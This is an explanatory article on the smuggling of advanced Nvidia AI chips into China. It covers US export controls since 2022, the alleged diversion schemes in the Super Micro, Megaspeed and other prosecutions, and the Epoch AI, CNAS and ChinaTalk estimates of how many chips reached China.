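# AI chip smuggling to China: how much there is, and how US export controls are enforced

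## What do US export controls on AI chips forbid?

AI chip smuggling to China is the physical movement of advanced AI processors, most of them Nvidia products, into China without the licence that US law requires. The United States has restricted sales of these processors since October 2022 to help keep Chinese companies from gathering the computing power that frontier AI models need, for military or civilian use. Some chips still reach China, usually through third countries and shell companies, which exist mainly to hide the real buyer. The exact number is unknown, but *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that the total through the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Much of the evidence behind that range consists of allegations that no court has yet tested.

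Whether a shipment counts as smuggling depends on the rules in force at the time, and the US government has changed those rules several times since the start of 2025.

### Chips, servers and the companies that handle them

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for video games and do many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia dominates the market. Its A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100, H200 and H20 to Hopper, and the newer B200 and B300 to Blackwell. "Compute" is the usual word for the total computing power of a set of these chips.

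Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes them in Taiwan. Few customers buy bare chips. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build them into servers, commonly with eight chips each. These are heavy rack-mounted computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. The largest alleged diversion case involved about 80,000 chips in $2.5 billion worth of servers, based on Epoch AI's figures, which is about $31,000 per chip or $250,000 for an eight-chip server. Distributors and resellers then pass many of the servers on, often to cloud companies that rent out the compute.

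Nvidia may therefore never have dealt with the firm that ends up with its chips. AI chip companies also typically lack the long experience of exporting sensitive goods that defence contractors have, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS.

US export controls continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, because otherwise they would be easy to get around. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which cover three kinds of movement. Sending a chip from California to Malaysia is an export, sending it on from Malaysia to China is a re-export, and passing it to another company within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Any of the three can require a licence, even when the person moving the chip had no part in the original sale.

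US export controls can also apply to chips that never enter the United States, such as those made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made in foreign factories if they derive from US technology or software. The version for advanced chips applies to shipments to any destination, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

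The controls forbid moving a covered chip to a covered destination, user or use without a licence from BIS. BIS can grant licences, and in 2026 the US approved some sales to China. But for most of the period since 2022, BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal, so for buyers in China the controls were close to a ban.

### The controls on China since 2022

Earlier US measures had targeted chipmaking equipment or particular companies, such as the Chinese electronics firm Huawei, which BIS put on its list of restricted entities in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began controlling advanced chips as a class, based on their technical characteristics. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence if it reached set limits for both how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered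 Chinese customers the A800 and H800, close copies with slower connections that it could sell without a licence.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, and the A800 and H800 came under control as well. Nvidia's next answer was the H20, a Hopper chip with far less arithmetic power, which the company designed to fit below the new limits. China bought a lot of them. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too. (A separate worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never had much effect: the Trump administration declined to enforce it and later rescinded most of it.)

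The halt to H20 sales lasted three months. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration quietly reversed its policy in July 2025 and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Nvidia still had to apply for a licence, but the government was now willing to grant one. Even so, Nvidia had trouble resuming shipments. In August the administration announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers and give the US government 15% of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Washington had not published a regulation codifying the plan (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast, though it thought that $2 billion to $5 billion worth might ship if the "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

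Sales of the H20 still did not resume, because Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI suggests that the US reversal at first reduced demand for smuggled chips, but is unsure whether that demand returned when the legal supply did not appear.

Blackwell chips were still banned for sale to China in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The next concession came after a 2025 summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, when President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, the most powerful chip of the older Hopper generation. In January 2026 the US began to review export applications for the H200 case by case, subject to security conditions. Eligible chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba,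 Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent went through in August. US licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

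Two people familiar with the matter estimated that about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. CBS News also covered the announcement in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. She put licensed sales for the quarter that ended on October 25 at $2.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200, and Kessler's testimony suggests that sales before the summer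 were not large. Nvidia may not have recorded some of the chips as sales to China, or the unnamed sources' figure may be too high.

As of late November 2026, ten Chinese companies have had US approval to buy H200s, the Chinese government limits how many they may import, and Nvidia has no plans to send more.

### Four ways to obtain compute

Chinese companies get compute through four channels. The first, legal imports, includes licensed H200s, chips that buyers acquired before a control applied to them, and chips such as the H20 while they needed no licence. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already reached China, even if Beijing has not yet let it into the mainland.

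The second channel is domestic production, best known for Huawei's Ascend series of AI chips, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fabricates. TSMC also fabricated some Ascend chips in Taiwan, so not all of them were made domestically, and the US opened an investigation into TSMC's role. CNAS argues that Chinese AI companies still have strong reasons to want US chips, because they perform better, are available in larger numbers and have more mature software.

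A company can also use chips remotely without bringing them into China, usually by renting them from a cloud company in a third country. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described this remote access as generally permitted under US rules, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. That changed on November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule began to require licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China. In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable, so about the most one can say is that remote access was generally legal before the rule.

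Smuggling is often confused with diversion, which means sending a chip to a user or place other than the one the buyer declared to the seller or the US government. Smuggled chips have usually been diverted first, since a buyer who declared the real destination would need a licence. But a diverted chip may not end up in China. If a company tells its supplier that some servers are for Singapore and installs them in Indonesia, it has diverted them, whether it then rents them to a Chinese customer or to someone else. So when an investigator finds that servers are missing from a Malaysian data centre, that is evidence of diversion, but more evidence is needed to show that they reached China.

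Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so resellers there can advertise openly.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ enormously in speed, so adding these channels together or comparing two smuggling cases requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format common in AI work. To convert a batch of chips, one multiplies the number of each model by that model's speed relative to the H100 and adds up the results.

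Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) makes a large difference in the Super Micro case. US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips and assumes half were B200s, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. If the other half were Hopper chips that count for one each, the total would be 40,000 + (40,000 × 2.5), or 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure, with less rounding, is about 141,000. Older A100s count for less than one H100 each, so the 400 in a much smaller case come to only 126 H100e.

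| Chip | Approximate H100e per chip | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H20 | 0.15 | Licence required since April 2025; US willing to grant licences since July 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | Individual review of applications since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2.5 | Off limits as of November 2025 |

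The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 scores the same as an H100 even though it has far more memory, which helps with large models. The unit understates the H20 most. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 is more useful for running models than its score of 0.15 implies. China imported $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025. That was well over a million chips, which Epoch AI counts as around 220,000 H100e.

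## How do controlled chips reach China?

Most smuggled chips start out in an ordinary sale. A company in a transit country such as Malaysia or Singapore buys servers and declares that it will use them itself. Someone then sends them on to China without a licence. In one Los Angeles prosecution, the paperwork falsely claimed that the goods would stay in Malaysia or Singapore. It looked valid when the goods left the United States because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

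Every diversion case that Epoch AI knew of in April 2026 went through middlemen. Some middlemen know a good deal more than others, and much of what prosecutors have to prove is what the middlemen knew.

### From the server maker to the Chinese buyer

A server maker employs compliance staff to check that a buyer is a real business and will keep the servers. They have to rely heavily on documents from the buyer and on what their sales colleagues, who want the order to go through, tell them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that senior people who brought in business deceived the compliance team, so asking whether "the company" knew is not very useful.

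The servers often then pass through a distributor or reseller, which may be honest but adds another step between Nvidia and the final user. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, relied on this point when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as tracing diversion to Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That description fits some of the cases below, but it fits Megaspeed poorly because the company reportedly bought hardware directly from Nvidia.

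The next step is a front company, which has to pass for the end user. Some fronts have almost no operations, while others run a real business. A cloud company makes especially good cover because it has an obvious reason to buy thousands of chips and can show visitors a data centre where some of them are running. With either kind of front, somebody at the company has to sign papers naming it as the end user while knowing that the servers will go elsewhere.

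The freight company may know only what is on the label, which may be false. Prosecutors in Houston allege that goods at a US warehouse were stripped of Nvidia's markings and relabelled "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist.

The broker usually knows the most about the deal, because he works with both the Chinese customer and the front company. The customer may plan to use the chips itself or resell them. It has little reason to hide the purchase from the Chinese authorities, since the licence requirement exists only in US law. American prosecutors can charge a person in China who helps arrange an illegal export, but they cannot easily arrest him there. So the people who handle the servers before they reach China bear most of the legal risk.

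The profits are large enough to attract people to that part of the work. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. At that rate, an eight-chip server that cost $250,000 would sell for $375,000 to $500,000. Mark-ups vary widely among the few deals described in the press. A trader named Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million and sold for $103 million, a mark-up of more than 100%. A broker known as "Mike" handled 4,800 chips that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a mark-up of less than 30%. The front company, the freight company and the brokers all have to be paid out of the mark-up.

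### The Super Micro indictment of March 2026

The largest case became public on March 19, 2026, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men, who are presumed innocent. The fullest official summary is the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a US server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department does not name the manufacturer, but AP's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men's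 conduct violated its policies.

According to prosecutors, the scheme began with demand from China. They say Liaw and Chang, two managers at Super Micro, worked closely with brokers who had customers there, then told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to place orders with Super Micro. The seller's managers were allegedly deciding what Company-1 should order on behalf of the brokers' customers.

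Super Micro still had to approve the orders internally. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records and sent false messages to make Company-1 look like the end user. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. They went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. There, prosecutors say, a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

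The men allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team and the US authorities. After the real servers left, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count. Nobody involved had a US licence to send the servers to China.

The indictment gives two dollar figures, and news reports often confuse them. Company-1, the pass-through firm, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, but not all of them necessarily went to China. Prosecutors explicitly say that at least $510 million worth were diverted to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. At $250,000 per server, that would be about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, in roughly three weeks.

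If prosecutors are right, the servers diverted to China were worth between $510 million and $2.5 billion, and probably well above the lower figure. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. If "most" means more than half of the $2.5 billion, more than $1.25 billion worth was diverted. The $510 million figure is better supported, though, because it is the only one for which prosecutors have given both dates and a dollar value.

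All three men faced charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and of conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Because these are conspiracy charges, a conviction would not necessarily establish how many servers reached China.

Sun has since pleaded guilty. His plea agreement, dated November 12, 2026, covers four counts, according to EconoTimes. He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He remains under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. His plea makes it considerably more believable that a conspiracy existed, but a jury would still have to decide whether Liaw took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is still at large.

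### Shuwei Shao and the new indictment

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. It said that the conspirators had acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers.

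Shao is a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, including one that the Justice Department says develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that he paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. They say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

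The new allegations include a case in which a compliance check worked. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly explained to Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed, which was unable to get through its vetting. The article is AI-assisted and based on the Justice Department's announcement and news reports.

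Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If so, the hold stopped Megaspeed from ordering under its own name, and the conspirators responded by trying to order through another company. At the usual eight chips per server, the order would contain over 8,000 chips, but these should not be counted as smuggled without evidence of delivery.

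The messages continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. According to prosecutors, Liaw told Shao in July that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Liaw also allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of an October *New York Times* article about Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and whether China was buying banned chips, and Shao allegedly replied with a sobbing emoji.

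If the messages are authentic, they are strong evidence about what Liaw knew but weaker evidence about quantities, because a salesman who asks for an order may not get it.

Shao is a fugitive, probably in China, and may never stand trial. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself, but AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that a separate criminal investigation of the company continues. Prosecutors refer several times to an "Owner-1" who seems to match Alice Huang's description, but they do not name her or accuse her of a crime. They also do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

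Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different firms, partly because reporting at the time suggested that Megaspeed got its hardware from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. The new indictment alleges that Megaspeed also got servers from Super Micro. It is unclear whether the orders that Shao arranged are part of Company-1's $2.5 billion or additional to it.

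### Megaspeed and the 50,000 missing GPUs

Megaspeed buys large numbers of GPUs and rents out the compute, mostly from data centres outside China. Such a company is often called a neocloud. Renting to Chinese customers from abroad was generally legal until the rule of November 2026, so Megaspeed did not need to smuggle chips to serve them. This also makes the company hard to judge from outside, because a successful neocloud and a front company would both be expected to buy huge amounts of Nvidia hardware.

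Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia gave it a sought-after approval within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Nvidia had looked at Megaspeed as a prospective customer and that its lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). A new company might well have no revenue, but unclear ownership is more worrying in a trade that relies on shell companies.

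The best-known evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia found at its sites, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. From its founding through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

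Some of the 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue, and Megaspeed may have sold some to other companies outside China. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were diverted to China. But they make up more than a third of the GPUs Megaspeed imported, a legitimate company should be able to say where they are, and chips that expensive lose value quickly if nobody uses them.

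The December indictment does not explain the gap either. Bloomberg counted hardware that Megaspeed had imported. Shao's alleged role was to buy servers without Megaspeed's name on the order, so those servers would probably be missing from the 136,000 as well. If both accounts are right, Megaspeed had two ways to get chips to China, and finding out about one would not help much in estimating the size of the other.

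Companies linked to Alice Huang's family and business associates listed up to $270 million worth of AI servers and modules in China, according to financing records that Reuters found in a Chinese central-bank registry (China Money Network, *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers*, 2026). The records don't show whether the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered China.

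One entry lists 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs, with a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs" (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is about 0.97 petaflops per GPU, close to the speed of the H100 and H800, which are equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The GPUs were very unlikely to be H20s, which are far slower. But they could have been H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

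Bloomberg has reported that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This is harder to explain innocently because the chips came out after the October 2023 rules, so Chinese companies could never have legally stocked up on them without a licence. The report is good evidence that controlled chips reached the site, but not that Megaspeed supplied them.

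Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Justice Department now says that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps to divert controlled technology (Shalev, 2026, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*). The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in late November 2026. Shortly afterwards, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

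### Smaller prosecutions

Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, Texas, used a simpler method. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

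In the Hao Global case, the shell company was American, unlike the foreign buyer that Super Micro's compliance team dealt with. A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, so the supplier did not need to apply for an export licence, and checks on buyers in Malaysia or Singapore would not have covered the sale. The main deception came later, when Hao Global described the goods for shipment.

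The case led to a plea deal, so at least part of it is no longer just an allegation. The usual headline figure, $160 million worth of chips, comes from prosecutors and includes attempted exports. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China. At $31,000 each, they would be worth about $55 million, roughly a third of the headline figure.

Despite its name, Janford Realtor, in Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors. They say the group behind it received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. In a larger and newer case, prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, shipped servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. Dennis puts the alleged value of the scheme at $300 million, of which $176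 million appears in wire payments.

Some alleged plots may not have moved any chips. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a hardware company in California and planned to send them to China through Thailand. Seeking chips can be enough for a conspiracy charge, even if none reach China.

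Taiwan has also brought a case. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China. Counting all 130 would overstate the number that allegedly reached China by about three-quarters.

| Case | Alleged amount | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million explicitly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
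| Shao's purchases for Megaspeed | Order for over 1,000 servers; deliveries unclear | Shao charged and at large; Megaspeed not charged |
| Hao Global | $160 million, including attempts; 1,776 chips probably reached China | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | Charges filed in November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million | Charges filed by October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars' worth sought | Charges filed in March 2026 |
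| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

EconoTimes looked at five US prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. It found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that set prosecutors back by excluding key evidence.

Other allegations rest only on press reports. In one case, Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore partner of Nvidia, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and Chinese government filings later linked the servers to an AI company in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company got the servers. The sale may have been legal if it took place before October 2023.

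### The resale market inside China

Prosecutors mostly see chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Journalists have been able to investigate sales in China because sellers there look for customers openly. Epoch AI brings together the main investigations.

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of controlled chips on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips for sale each month. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

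These numbers are uncertain because both newspapers spoke to only a minority of the sellers they found. A seller who claims to have banned chips may have fewer than he says, or none, and several shops may be offering the same stock. But reporters saw contracts and photographs of smuggled chips, so the market certainly existed.

The individual sellers varied widely in scale. A college student had six A100s and a merchant in Shenzhen had 60, while a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, apparently for about 2,400 chips. That order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Nvidia can therefore inspect smuggled servers in person without establishing who will use them.

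Most reporting in 2024 suggested that the smuggling was done by many small traders, but by mid-2025 there was evidence of much bigger ones. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips had gone to China since the H20 restriction in April. It described the B200, then Nvidia's newest widely sold AI chip, as the "most sought-after — and widely available" model. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. The chips came in servers from Super Micro, Dell and Asus.

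Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion would have bought about 24,000 chips at resale prices, or around $42,000 each. The small traders of 2024 may still be active, and they may always have been reselling chips, a few dozen at a time, from shipments that a larger operation had brought in.

The *Financial Times* figure of $1 billion may also overlap heavily with the Super Micro indictment, so adding the two could count many of the same servers twice. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, within the period the newspaper covered. The $510 million is apparently what Company-1 paid, while the $1 billion is what buyers in China paid. At 1.5 to 2 times Company-1's price, the servers in the indictment would have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion. The overlap cannot be complete, because the newspaper also found Dell and Asus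 servers on sale.

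## How many chips have been smuggled?

Several hundred thousand chips had probably been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 660,000 H100s, but the true total could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. Specific allegations cover far fewer chips, about 157,000 in Epoch AI's database of cases from 2024 and 2025. Only one of the database's figures, 1,776 chips for Hao Global, comes from a plea deal.

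Even if all the allegations by prosecutors and journalists are true, they account for only about a third of the estimated chips. Researchers have to infer the rest from the few sellers and schemes that have come to light.

### The forecasts of 2023

When the trade was still small, Grunewald and Aird (2023) forecast its size in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They thought only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023. For 2025 they forecast 5,500, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

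The forecast for 2025 was conditional on people with at least the tacit backing of the Chinese state aiming for large-scale smuggling, and on the US adding no countermeasures. Grunewald and Aird considered two smuggling methods. In the first, shell companies placed small orders with Nvidia's distributors. The forecasters assumed that about 60% of the 21 distributors Nvidia listed in ten likely transit countries would sell to shell companies at any given time, that each would have about three such customers, and that each customer would buy about 100 chips a year. This gave a median of 1,500 chips. In the second, a few real cloud companies served as fronts and bought in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, which gave 14,000 chips. The overall forecast fell between the two, partly because Grunewald and Aird suspected that smuggling on this scale is harder in practice than it seems.

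Later that month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist, estimated thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, again if smugglers made a concerted effort. Fist and Grunewald later restated this as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024.

Both forecasts now look much too low. More recent median estimates for 2025 are above 200,000 chips, the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval. Those are also estimates, so they don't conclusively show that the forecasts were too low. But the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say went to China in three weeks of 2025 would hold about 16,000 chips, nearly three times the median forecast for the whole year.

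The forecasters' main mistake seems to have been underestimating order sizes. They assumed a shell company would buy 100 chips a year, but in 2024 reporters found some brokers who had handled more than 2,000 in a single order. The forecasters also expected large-scale smuggling to wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, because the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023, were nearly as good as the banned models.

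### The CNAS estimate for 2024

When Grunewald and Fist published a new estimate for CNAS in June 2025, they could by then draw on press investigations. Their median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. They used Monte Carlo simulation, as ChinaTalk and Epoch AI later did.

A Monte Carlo simulation is a way to calculate with uncertain numbers. The researcher gives each input a range and decides how likely the values within it are. A computer then draws a random value for each input, combines them and records the result, usually repeating this many thousands of times. Half of the results lie below the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Repeating the draws, even 200,000 times, does not correct errors in the input ranges.

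The main part of the CNAS model has two inputs, the number of vendors in China and the number of chips each one sells. For vendors, CNAS started from the 70 or so that the *Wall Street Journal* had found. It used a 90% interval of 38 to 150, about half to double that number, because some of the 70 might be fake or duplicates and other vendors might not advertise. For sales, it used 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

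It is possible to do this calculation by hand. When a true value is as likely to be half the best guess as double it, the middle of the range is the square root of its two ends multiplied together, not their ordinary average. (Statisticians call this kind of distribution lognormal.)

- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Chips smuggled in 2024: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

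Multiplying the two low ends gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million, but a simulation rarely draws two extreme values at once. If both inputs are lognormal and the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI takes it to be, 90% of the results fall between about 19,000 and 745,000. Epoch AI reports a similar range for the full CNAS model, 20,000 to 800,000, so these two inputs account for nearly all of the result.

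Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. The low end for sales per vendor is about the same as the average CNAS calculated from news reports, roughly 200 chips per vendor per year. If 75 vendors each sold that many, the total for 2024 would be about 15,000 chips rather than 118,000.

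CNAS had a reason to choose a higher estimate, because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A vendor who fills one order of 4,800 sells as much as 24 vendors at the reported average, so a few such vendors would be enough to raise the total. But CNAS acknowledges that the press is more likely to hear about large orders. The median therefore depends heavily on how common large vendors are, which could not be determined from the 2024 reporting.

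Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the card listings. Applied to all 132 listings, those averages imply about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). However, only some sellers gave a figure, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, so the listings are better evidence that a market existed than of its size.

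The other part of the CNAS model covers cloud companies acting as fronts. CNAS assumed between one and ten of them, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them on to China. It chose the upper limit on orders because larger ones tended to make the news, and it assumed that a front would have to keep some chips running to look like a real business. The middle values give about 65,000 chips a year. But CNAS thought there was only a 20% chance that anyone was smuggling this way on a large scale in 2024, so the fronts add little to its median. (It set aside another 5% for the possibility that the whole framework was wrong.)

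That 20% now seems low. The two largest cases to become public since CNAS wrote, Company-1 and Megaspeed, each involve bulk orders by a company in Southeast Asia. Many of the chips shipped in 2025.

CNAS says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and in another that this is more likely than not. The model supports only the second, weaker claim.

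### ChinaTalk's total for two years

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, extended the count to the end of 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e. The article must be from 2026, not April 2025 as Epoch AI lists it, because Zakaria discusses charges against Super Micro executives that became public in March 2026.

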